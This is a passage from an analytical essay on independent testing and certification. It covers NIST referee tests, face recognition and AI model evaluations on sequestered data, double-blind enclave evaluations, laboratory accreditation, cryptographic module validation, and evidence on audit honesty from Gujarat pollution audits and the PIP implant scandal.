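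Publishing the plan in advance gave Newman a fair chance to correct the test. Because he did not take it, his later objections were much less credible. The result did not persuade him, but the court only needed one it could defend against his objections.

### The Aquella case

NBS had learned in the 1940s that a sound measurement can still cause trouble if the wrong people control the report. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, describes the case of a waterproofing paint called Aquella. In 1942 a Swiss scientist, Leandro Tomarkin, told the Bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, about the paint, which French engineers had supposedly used on the Maginot Line. Tomarkin said he had no financial interest in it. Any well-equipped private laboratory could have tested the paint, and the Bureau did not normally do such work for private individuals. But the country was rushing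 to put up wartime buildings and needed cheap waterproofing, so Briggs agreed to test it.

The Bureau's staff tested the paint on four walls that summer, with help from Tomarkin and the paint's manufacturer. In a December 1942 report, the staff rated two walls "excellent" and two "good". Such tests normally took several years, but nobody marked the report as preliminary. It carried a notice that its contents were confidential and not for use in advertising. The Bureau gave Tomarkin a copy.

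The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, then asked for later results. By June 1943, after more exposure, the Bureau rated three of the walls "good" and one "poor". Under the Bureau's rules, a report for another agency belonged to that agency, and Tomarkin probably never received this one.

Three months later the company that now made Aquella applied to New York City's Board of Standards and Appeals for approval, and Tomarkin appeared on its behalf. The board's chairman had seen the first report and asked Briggs for permission to quote it. Briggs refused to let him publish extracts but allowed city officials to use the report among themselves. He did not mention the second report. In June 1944 the board approved the paint and printed the first report in full in its bulletin.

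Briggs found out a year later and sent the board the later results. By then the paint had a reputation, and around the end of 1945 *Forbes* and *Reader's Digest* published admiring articles that misstated the Bureau's findings. The new director, Edward Condon, wrote to both magazines that Aquella was no more effective than other coatings, and the Bureau sent copies of his letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. After would-be distributors complained through the governor of Georgia, the Secretary of Commerce retracted the letter, and the Bureau sent out a summary of its data instead. The Trade Commission did not order the sellers to stop making various claims for the paint until 1953.

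Nobody in this dispute questioned the Bureau's measurements. The confidentiality rule failed because it bound only the Bureau. The company had a strong incentive to show officials the favourable report, while the Bureau kept the less favourable one from the people who most needed it. NIST concludes that sending the second report to the manufacturers and the New York board might have prevented some of the trouble. Such selective disclosure could not happen in the Newman case, because NBS filed a single report with the court and both sides had it.

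### Rules on clients, brands and advertising

By 1953 the Bureau had a settled policy, which its director, Allen Astin, described to a Senate committee. The Bureau tested commercial products for government agencies that wanted to buy or regulate them. It tested for the general public only occasionally, when no one else had the facilities or when the parties wanted a referee. Its publications avoided brand names unless the manufacturers agreed, and manufacturers could not use the Bureau's name in advertising. Even in a series on building materials that named products, the Bureau stated that it was a fact-finding organisation and did not "approve" any material.

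The Bureau was cautious because it had no good way to report test results on commercial products. If it publicly named a product that failed, the maker could complain of unfair treatment. If it praised a product, as Briggs pointed out to the New York board, competitors could complain that it had not tested theirs. Leaving out names did not help much, because any maker could then say that his product was different from the ones tested, as the promoters of the AD-X2 battery additive did.

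These rules protected the Bureau better than they protected buyers. Paint buyers want to know which brand keeps water out, but the Bureau often had relevant data that it would not publish by brand name. It would have been fairer to test all the leading brands by the same method and publish every result. Briggs considered this "very difficult", and it would have cost far more than the Bureau was spending. In 1952, all its testing for government buyers and regulators took about 1% of its budget, and the regulators' share was only $25,000.

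### Screening inventors' proposals

NBS could not run full tests for the thousands of inventors who wanted government money after the oil crisis of the 1970s. Under a 1974 law, it evaluated their energy-related inventions and the Department of Energy decided which to fund. NIST's *Energy Related Inventions Program* (1990) reports more than 26,000 evaluations since 1975 and 486 recommendations, a success rate of under 2%.

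The National Bureau of Standards' *Energy Related Inventions Program* (1987) describes how the work was done in stages. Staff first checked that a proposal was within the programme's scope and clear enough to assess. They then collected brief opinions from scientists and engineers on whether the invention was technically feasible, would save or supply much energy, and could succeed commercially. Only the promising ones received a detailed analysis and a formal report. Of the 8,172 inventions for which NBS had recorded the stage of development by September 1987, 783 reached the detailed analysis and 277 were recommended. NBS sent inventors the outcome by letter, with a copy of the review if their invention had reached the last stage.

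Most of this was expert judgment, without any measurement by NBS. About a fifth of the recommended inventions in that group were still only concepts, so there was nothing to test. When a recommendation relied on the inventor's own data, NBS could add that someone needed to confirm the data under controlled conditions. The Department of Energy did no further technical evaluation, but it could refuse support for reasons of policy or money. By September 1987 it had awarded $20.3 million to 277 inventions, an average of about $73,000.

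Because NBS judged inventions but did not fund them, it had no grants of its own to defend. But the status reports follow only the inventions that NBS recommended, so they can't be used to estimate how many good ones it turned away. Commercial prospects are also much harder to judge than power, and an inventor who disagreed with NBS about the market could not appeal to a measurement.

### Cost and reach

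The main objection to referee tests is that they are too slow and expensive to check more than a few claims. The court originally allowed thirty days for the tests, but Newman's machine arrived at NBS on 24 January 1986 and NBS filed its report on 26 June. The district court later ordered Newman to pay $103,015.48 for the tests. A bankruptcy court released him from the debt, and in *Joseph W. Newman v. Donald J. Quigg* (1990), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit declined to say whether the amount was reasonable. At that price, testing 26,000 inventions would have cost about $2.7 billion.

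Defenders of referee tests can answer that the tests are for disputes that nothing else has settled, and the Newman case supports them. The Patent Office had relied on theory, and Schuyler had weighed the witnesses and come to the wrong conclusion. Three years of litigation had not produced a measurement that both sides had to take seriously. By comparison, five months and $103,000 for a test look reasonable, especially since Newman was seeking investors as well as a patent. Two of his three witnesses at the trial had put money into the machine.

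Some of the delay was avoidable. Newman said he had offered the Patent Office his machine for testing during the original examination and that the examiner had refused. An early test with a published plan might have prevented much of the lawsuit, although Newman's later conduct suggests he would have fought the result anyway.

The defence works less well when the product can change or the property takes years to measure. Three months were enough to measure the power of Newman's machine, but not to learn how a paint would weather. Briggs also warned New York that the Aquella on sale might differ from what his staff had tested. If a manufacturer changes the formula, the old test no longer applies, and the buyer may have no way of knowing.

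## Blind tests on data that developers never see

Software avoids the problem that Briggs had with paint, because a laboratory can keep an exact copy of the program it tested and run it again years later. But developers who have seen the test questions can adjust a program until it answers them well, even if it gets no better at anything else. With AI, this can happen by accident, because developers train their systems on huge collections of text and images that may include the questions.

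Researchers call this contamination, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it is common. Xu and colleagues found strong signs of it in about half of the 31 language models they examined in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2026 that it inflates scores, especially those of larger models. NIST's solution is to "sequester" the test data, keeping them secret and having developers send their programs to NIST. Its face recognition evaluations are the best-developed example.

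### Sending the software to the photographs

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the rules. A developer writes its program to fit an interface that NIST publishes, so that NIST can run every program the same way. The program must turn each photograph into a "template", a numerical description of the face, and score how similar two templates are. The developer signs an agreement and sends the finished program to NIST, which tests it without needing to know how it works.

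NIST first runs the program on a few validation images that the developer has also used, and checks that its outputs are identical to the developer's. This makes it hard for the developer to blame a bad result on a faulty installation. NIST then times the program and runs it on photographs that the developer has never seen. The program is not allowed to learn from them or contact another computer. If NIST catches a program trying to open a connection, it stops all of that organisation's tests, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation.

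Some developers would like NIST to supply training images, but it refuses. Grother and colleagues argue that customers almost always use these programs as delivered, so a program that adapted to the test images would not represent normal use.

NIST publishes the results under the developers' names and updates the comparison whenever it finishes testing a new program. Testing another program takes little more than computer time, unlike testing another brand of paint, and no competitor has grounds to complain that NIST left it out.

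### Two kinds of error

At a passport gate, a program compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport and accepts the traveller if the similarity score reaches a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the program wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate. To compare programs fairly, testers therefore set each program's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compare the false non-match rates.

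A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 is low enough for a gate, where someone with a stolen passport gets one comparison. It is much too high for searching a large database. If the police compare a photograph with a million other people's faces, they should expect

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any false match down to 1%, the program would need a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million.

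NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses separate measures for searches. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. NIST also distinguishes automatic identification from investigation, in which the program has no threshold and lists the most similar faces for a person to examine. An investigator who forgets this may mistake the top face for a match, although the program lists faces even when the person is not in the database.

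An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019 NIST published a study that tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. It needed no new help from the developers because it already had their software. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

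If a face recognition threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, searching a million faces from each group would produce about 10 false matches for the first and 1,000 for the second.

Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training photographs matters, but NIST could not establish the cause because it had tested the algorithms as black boxes. The results are also for algorithms from 2019, and many developers have replaced theirs since.

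### The face tests today

NIST has since split the programme in two. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, one part (FRTE) tests whether software can identify people, and the other (FATE) tests software that analyses images, for example to judge their quality. The submission rules have not changed. NIST now runs separate tests for twins, masked faces, age estimation and "morphs", which blend two people's faces into one passport photograph. It also now regularly studies demographic differences as part of the programme.

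The one-to-one test alone had six scenarios in October 2026, according to Neurotechnology, a participating developer. The scenarios use combinations of visa photographs, mugshots, and images from border crossings and kiosks. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported two newcomers and half a dozen returning developers in a single update in March 2026.

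The programme depends on federal funding, and NIST suspended it during the government shutdown of October 2025. Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* called this the shutdown's most consequential pause for the industry, because companies time product launches and sales to new NIST results. No other tester could simply take over, because none had the photographs.

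### What the results give away

Developers can learn something about the secret photographs from their test results. A developer can submit a program, read the results, change the program and submit it again. After enough rounds, the program may work better on NIST's photographs than on faces in general.

Choosing the best of several results exaggerates performance, even without deliberate tuning. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a program, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of three scores will be 0.85 points too high, and the best of 27 about two points too high. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that one AI company had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer.

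NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to slow down tuning. It also archives its test reports, so a developer cannot easily hide a poor result. Large sets of photographs keep random errors small. But NIST's reports give error rates for different populations and types of image, which can help honest developers find faults and also help those who only want a better rank.

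In January 2026 a face recognition algorithm from Entrust placed 178th in one category, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The ranking cannot show how much of such a gain would carry over to other photographs. Tests on new photographs could show this, and NIST runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on any new collection it obtains.

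NIST also needs new photographs because old ones gradually stop resembling the ones that customers take. Cameras change, and an airport kiosk produces different images from a visa office. Changing the test normally prevents comparison of new scores with old ones, but NIST can run the same program on both collections to see how much of the difference comes from the photographs. It does not normally do this for a developer's older algorithms. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an old algorithm may therefore be missing from the main results even if it is better than its successors.

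### Who takes part, and whose faces

Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away, though customers can press them to take part. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, buyers often expect a NIST evaluation and sometimes explicitly require one. As with the Aquella paint, the program a company submits may differ from the one it sells. NIST's validation step only confirms that its copy behaves like the developer's copy, so a careful buyer would require the tested version in the contract.

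Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outsiders cannot check whether NIST has labelled a photograph with the wrong name, whereas anyone could recalculate the efficiency of Newman's machine from the published readings. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, from ICLR Blogposts, raises two further objections to private tests of language models. The companies that hold the data may do business with the developers they test, and the experts who write the answers may favour models trained on their own work. The first objection hardly applies to NIST, which has no such clients. The second does not apply to testing whether two photographs show the same person, but it would matter if NIST began grading essays or advice.

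Other critics object to how NIST got the photographs. The tests in NIST's *MBE-STILL Report* already used visa photographs and police mugshots, from a population of nearly 4 million people. Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont argued in *Slate* in 2019 that people in these collections, including immigrants, arrested people and abused children, had never agreed to help companies improve their products. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the images for their own purposes, that it followed the rules on human subjects when using them, and that it had never received the images of abused children, which stayed at the Department of Homeland Security.

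This reply deals with legality and security but not with consent. NIST could use volunteers, but it would be hard to recruit 8 million of them, and posed photographs would be less like the ones police and border officers use. A smaller test with volunteers would still be enough to compare ordinary error rates, but it would be much less useful for measuring very rare errors or differences between small groups.

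### Sharing the documents and hiding the answers

Since 1992 NIST has also run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in which researchers compare search systems. TREC deals with leaks in a different way, by having the answers written only after the researchers submit their results. NIST gives every group the same large collection of documents and a set of new search topics, often 50. Each group runs its own system on its own computers and sends NIST a ranked list of documents for every topic.

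To score the lists, NIST needs to know which documents are relevant, but no one can read hundreds of thousands of documents for each topic. It therefore pools the top documents from many lists, typically 100 from each. Forty lists give at most 4,000 documents, and usually far fewer because the lists overlap. A human assessor reads these and marks each as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

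Pooling can be unfair to an unusual system that finds good documents no other system ranked highly. NIST checked for this by removing the documents that only one group had contributed to the pool and rescoring that group. With large and varied pools, the scores usually changed little. Assessors also disagree about relevance. Ellen Voorhees of NIST found in the late 1990s that the documents two assessors considered relevant overlapped by less than half, but the order of the systems stayed nearly the same whichever assessor's judgments she used. TREC scores are therefore poor absolute measurements but good evidence that one system is better than another.

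After each round NIST publishes the judgments, so the topics can no longer serve as a blind test, but researchers can use them to develop better systems. NIST then writes new topics for the next round. Because the groups run their own systems, NIST has to trust them not to adjust a supposedly automatic system after reading the topics. It reduces the temptation by forbidding participants to use TREC results in advertising.

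In a 2010 study for NIST, economists at RTI International estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. They also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009. Both estimates depend heavily on what would have happened without TREC, and the economists had to rely largely on people who had benefited from it to judge that. The figures can't be applied to the face recognition tests, because much of TREC's value came from test collections that researchers could keep and reuse, which a sequestered test doesn't provide.

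### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests many kinds of AI model on data withheld from developers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations can supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can supply models. The organisations learn how well models perform their tasks, and the developers learn how their models compare with others. AITE is separate from CAISI's evaluations of the most advanced models.

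According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model that fits the interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and protects both models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret. It publishes each score with its uncertainty and the name of the submitting organisation. Testing of outside models was due to begin in August 2026. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of models and tests, and it has set no dates for the later phases. It hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

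The first three tasks all involve images:

- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and experts have to tune them by adjusting voltages. The model looks at part of a diagram of measurements and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two.
- **Genome variants.** The model looks at an image of DNA sequencing data and decides whether a list of genetic variants for that region is entirely correct.
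- **Public safety.** The model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency.

The programme's first results came from a single model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1" and describes only as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The table compares its scores, from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with the scores someone could get without looking at the images. Lower scores are better.

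| Task | Trials | Example model (95% interval) | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 |

The quantum-dot score is the average squared error of the three probabilities. Always answering "one third" for each state gives an error of 2/3 for the true state and 1/3 for each of the others, for a score of 2/9, or 0.22. The example model did worse than this. The genome score is the average of the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Always accepting gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. The example model did worse than that too, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44. These results show that the test works from end to end, but they don't show what the best current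 models can do.

The public-safety result looks much better, but its uncertainty is wrong if NIST used the scoring formula it published. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes 99 uneventful scenes for every emergency. The score is therefore

miss rate + (20 × 99) × false alarm rate = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate.

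With at most 3,000 uneventful scenes, a single false alarm would have added at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model must have raised none and missed about 7% of the emergencies. But a model that raises no false alarms in 3,000 scenes could still have an underlying false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would raise its score to about 2, worse than if it never raised an alarm. NIST's interval leaves out this possibility because NIST calculates it by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and resampling cannot produce a false alarm if there were none in those results.

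It is also odd to treat a dispatcher's wasted glance at some pictures as 20 times worse than a missed emergency. If NIST meant that a missed emergency is 20 times worse, the multiplier would be about 5 instead of 1,980, and the narrow interval would be much more reasonable. Outsiders can notice such problems because NIST publishes its scoring formulas, even though it keeps the images secret.

The emergencies in the test come from scripted videos, so a model that recognises them may still do badly with real ones. NIST warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new data.

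### When neither side will share

Makers of face recognition software are willing to send NIST their programs. A company with a leading AI model has more to lose, because anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without paying. Evaluators usually send their questions to the company's computers instead, where the company could read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust without privacy for evaluators.

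In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that its owners do not share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards. OpenMined's software has since been part of a trial with Google that did not include NIST as a partner. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August.

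The method uses a "secure enclave", a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so even the company operating it cannot read the contents. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the chip first produces a signed fingerprint of all the software on the machine, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on. The company then sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. Each side must approve the code before it runs. A side can hide parts of its own code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave releases the agreed results and then shuts down.

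In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and the UK AISI, using an old public model and five rows of test data. The 2026 trial used material that both sides wanted to protect. The evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own questions. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

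The trial still required some trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them, and here the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. A Google service also verified the fingerprint, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits, and AVERI knew about the hidden code when it accepted the arrangement. The trial is good evidence that organisations can run such a test, but weaker evidence that Google could not have read the questions. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would strengthen the evidence on this second point.

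An enclave also does not show that the model inside it is the one the company sells. An evaluator could check this by giving both the enclave and the public product the same non-secret questions and comparing the answers, much as NIST uses its validation images.

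## Accrediting other laboratories to do the testing

NIST can test face recognition programs itself because each test takes little more than computer time. Most products need physical tests, such as putting a thermometer in a water bath, setting fire to a mattress or trying to pick a lock, and NIST has only about 2,500 staff for all its work. Governments therefore leave most product testing to outside laboratories and check the laboratories instead. Members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) accredited more than 114,600 laboratories in 2024, according to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*.

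The drawback is that the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which brings back the conflict of interest that a public institute avoids.

### How a laboratory gets its accreditation

Delegation depends on two kinds of documentary standard. One sets out how to test a product, such as a fever thermometer. The other, ISO/IEC 17025, sets the requirements for a competent laboratory, whatever it tests. The laboratory must have the technical skill to produce valid results and a management system, with written procedures for tasks such as handling samples, keeping records and correcting mistakes.

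NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes the procedure. A laboratory applies for accreditation in particular tests and sends in its documents. An assessor who knows the field reads them, then visits for one to five days to examine equipment and records, interview staff and watch them work. The laboratory has 30 days to respond to each fault, with an analysis of the cause and evidence of the correction. If NVLAP is satisfied, it issues a certificate listing the tests it covers. Assessors return during the first year and every two years after that. NVLAP arranges most visits in advance but can also make unannounced ones.

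Proficiency tests check a laboratory's results, since an assessor only sees how people work while they are being watched. The organiser sends a laboratory a sample with known properties, or sends similar samples to many laboratories and compares their answers, often using the E score from comparisons between national institutes. NVLAP treats a bad result, or a failure to take part, as a fault. It suspends or refuses accreditation if the laboratory does not resolve the problem, and it publishes suspensions on its website. NIST's scientists contribute their expertise to this work. NIST (2010) mentions proficiency tests for masses and stopwatches, and a NIST lighting specialist who also assessed lighting laboratories.

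If a laboratory can tell which sample is the proficiency test, it can give that sample to its best technician and measure it repeatedly. Passing then shows that the laboratory can do good work, but its routine work for clients may be worse.

Accreditors evaluate one another, much as the national institutes do. By October 2025, 121 of them had joined ILAC's mutual recognition arrangement, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*. In January 2026 a new body, Global ACI, took over the work of ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers (Global ACI, 2026). UKAS, the British accreditor, uses the slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere" for the system in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, but the German accreditor, DAkkS, points out that recognition across borders follows only if a government's rules or a private contract refer to the arrangement.

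Accreditors also depend on fees from the laboratories they judge, so adding another layer of supervision does not remove the conflict of interest. This conflict matters less for NVLAP, a government programme that only recovers its costs, than for private accreditors, which compete for customers.

### Validating a cryptographic module

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and protects the keys, such as a program in a phone or a chip in a disk drive. US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules that meet a government standard, now FIPS 140-3. NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment jointly run the validation programme. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing company, Lawlor (2025) counted 23 accredited laboratories worldwide.

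The first step is to test the algorithms with known answers. The basic encryption algorithm AES must always produce the same output from the same key and message. In a worked example in NIST's AES standard, the correct output begins 69c4e0d8, and a program that gets even one digit wrong fails. For validation, a NIST server sends a batch of inputs, the module calculates the outputs, and the server checks them. Because the server does the checking, the laboratory has little opportunity to be lenient.

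Random number generators need a different test, because a good one has no correct output to compare with. The laboratory collects samples from the source of randomness and runs statistical tests on them. Passing doesn't prove that the output is unpredictable, since the digits of pi would pass many of these tests and anyone can predict them. The vendor therefore also has to explain where the randomness comes from.

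A module can encrypt data correctly and still leave its keys where any other program can read them, so the laboratory reviews the source code as well as testing the module's functions. For hardware at the higher security levels, it also tests physical protections such as tamper seals. Lawlor estimates that testing a typical module at the lowest security level takes two to four months.

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the review that follows. The laboratory sends the government its evidence and a signed letter recommending validation. Once NIST has received any fee due, its staff look for obvious gaps, and the package then waits for a full review. The reviewers work from the laboratory's documents and do not repeat its tests. They send comments, and the laboratory answers them, sometimes after more testing. After both sides make a final check, NIST publishes the certificate, which is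 normally valid for five years.

### The queue for certificates

Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff in 2025. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, reported a government wait of 728 days in May 2024. Software companies release new versions far more often than that, so a buyer could have to choose between an old validated version and a newer one without a certificate. Agencies also had a deadline, because NIST accepted certificates under the previous standard only until 21 September 2026.

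In June 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates, valid for two years, after a less rigorous review. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* said they had much improved the queue, but Lawlor saw no significant effect on waiting times. In autumn 2025 the programme promised "focused" reviews for some modules, such as simple software, and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. NIST is also working on automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which laboratories submit their evidence in a structured form to make the review more efficient.

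NIST's *Modules In Process List* has become shorter. It had 236 modules in September 2025 and 205 in mid-August 2026, according to sec-certs' daily archive, *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. On 30 November 2026 it had 181 modules and gave the stage of 172 of them.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | Government | 13 |
| Under review | Government | 69 |
| Checking the laboratory's answers | Government | 19 |
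| Correcting gaps found in the first check | Laboratory | 13 |
| Answering the reviewers' comments | Laboratory | 52 |
| Payment or final check | Both | 6 |

The wait for a reviewer has nearly disappeared. Nine of the 13 modules waiting for one had joined the queue since 28 October, and the other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. By comparison, an Amazon module that joined the queue in May 2025 waited 329 days, then took 48 days to go from the start of its review to the final stage, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

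The whole process still takes months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. The reviewers were still considering the laboratory's answers at the end of November. The counts also cannot show how much of the improvement came from faster work and how much from less checking.

More than a third of the listed modules had been sent back to the laboratories, so reviewers evidently often have questions about the work of accredited laboratories. The list does not show whether these questions concern security flaws or missing documents. If most are about documents, software could handle many of them.

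### When the client chooses the tester

A laboratory that fails too many products may lose clients to one that fails fewer, and this can affect its results even if nobody offers a bribe. A laboratory that is too lenient also risks its reputation and accreditation, but whether that is enough to keep it honest is an empirical question. The question matters wherever private firms check other firms, including in proposals for independent organisations to verify AI systems. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

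In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Plants in a later study hired private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's business. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

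Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 240 that kept the old system and a group of 233 with new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
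- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, at three-quarters of it or more, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced this to about 5%.

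Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. A change in which auditors took the work therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. How honestly the same firms reported depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. This result is less certain than the one about false reports, because the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were real, however. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while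 the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Slightly dirty plants therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better testing changed behaviour only where the board was prepared to act on the results.

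Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The rules also depend on one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not assigned at random. If the fee did not cover the measurements, even a willing auditor would have to skip some. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

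The board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. The plant still pays, but software now picks the auditor and the fee is fixed. This seems a sensible compromise, because a plant that cannot withdraw its business has much less influence over the auditor. But the experiment lasted only two years and paid auditors from research funds, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

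### Certifying the factory instead of the product

An honest inspector can also miss a dangerous product if its job is to inspect something other than the product. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) before the implants left the market in 2010. PIP had used industrial silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than medical-grade silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met the safety rules. It argued in its defence that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

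PIP had appointed TÜV to audit its quality system. In such an audit, the inspector checks whether a firm has sound procedures for tasks such as buying materials and testing batches, and whether its records show that staff follow them. This works well for finding carelessness but badly for finding fraud, because the firm writes the records and usually knows when the inspector is coming.

A product test would have meant taking implants from hospital shelves and analysing the gel. The test could have been small. If half the implants contained the wrong silicone, the chance of missing it in five random samples would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

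Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. In France, one court found TÜV liable in 2013, another cleared it in 2015, and Hielard and Taix (2018) reported that the country's highest civil court had ordered a retrial.

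The European court also said that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but the duties it described were poorly suited to that purpose. A patient who hears that an implant has a safety certificate will reasonably assume that somebody independent has looked at one of the implants.

### Which checks are worth paying for

Paperwork is useful when someone compares it with evidence its writer does not control. PIP's invoices could have exposed the fraud because its suppliers had their own records of what they sold. Similarly, a proficiency test checks whether a laboratory's procedures lead to the right answer. A second official who reads the same laboratory report can find gaps and contradictions but cannot recognise a plausible invented result, and another certificate for the same management system adds even less.

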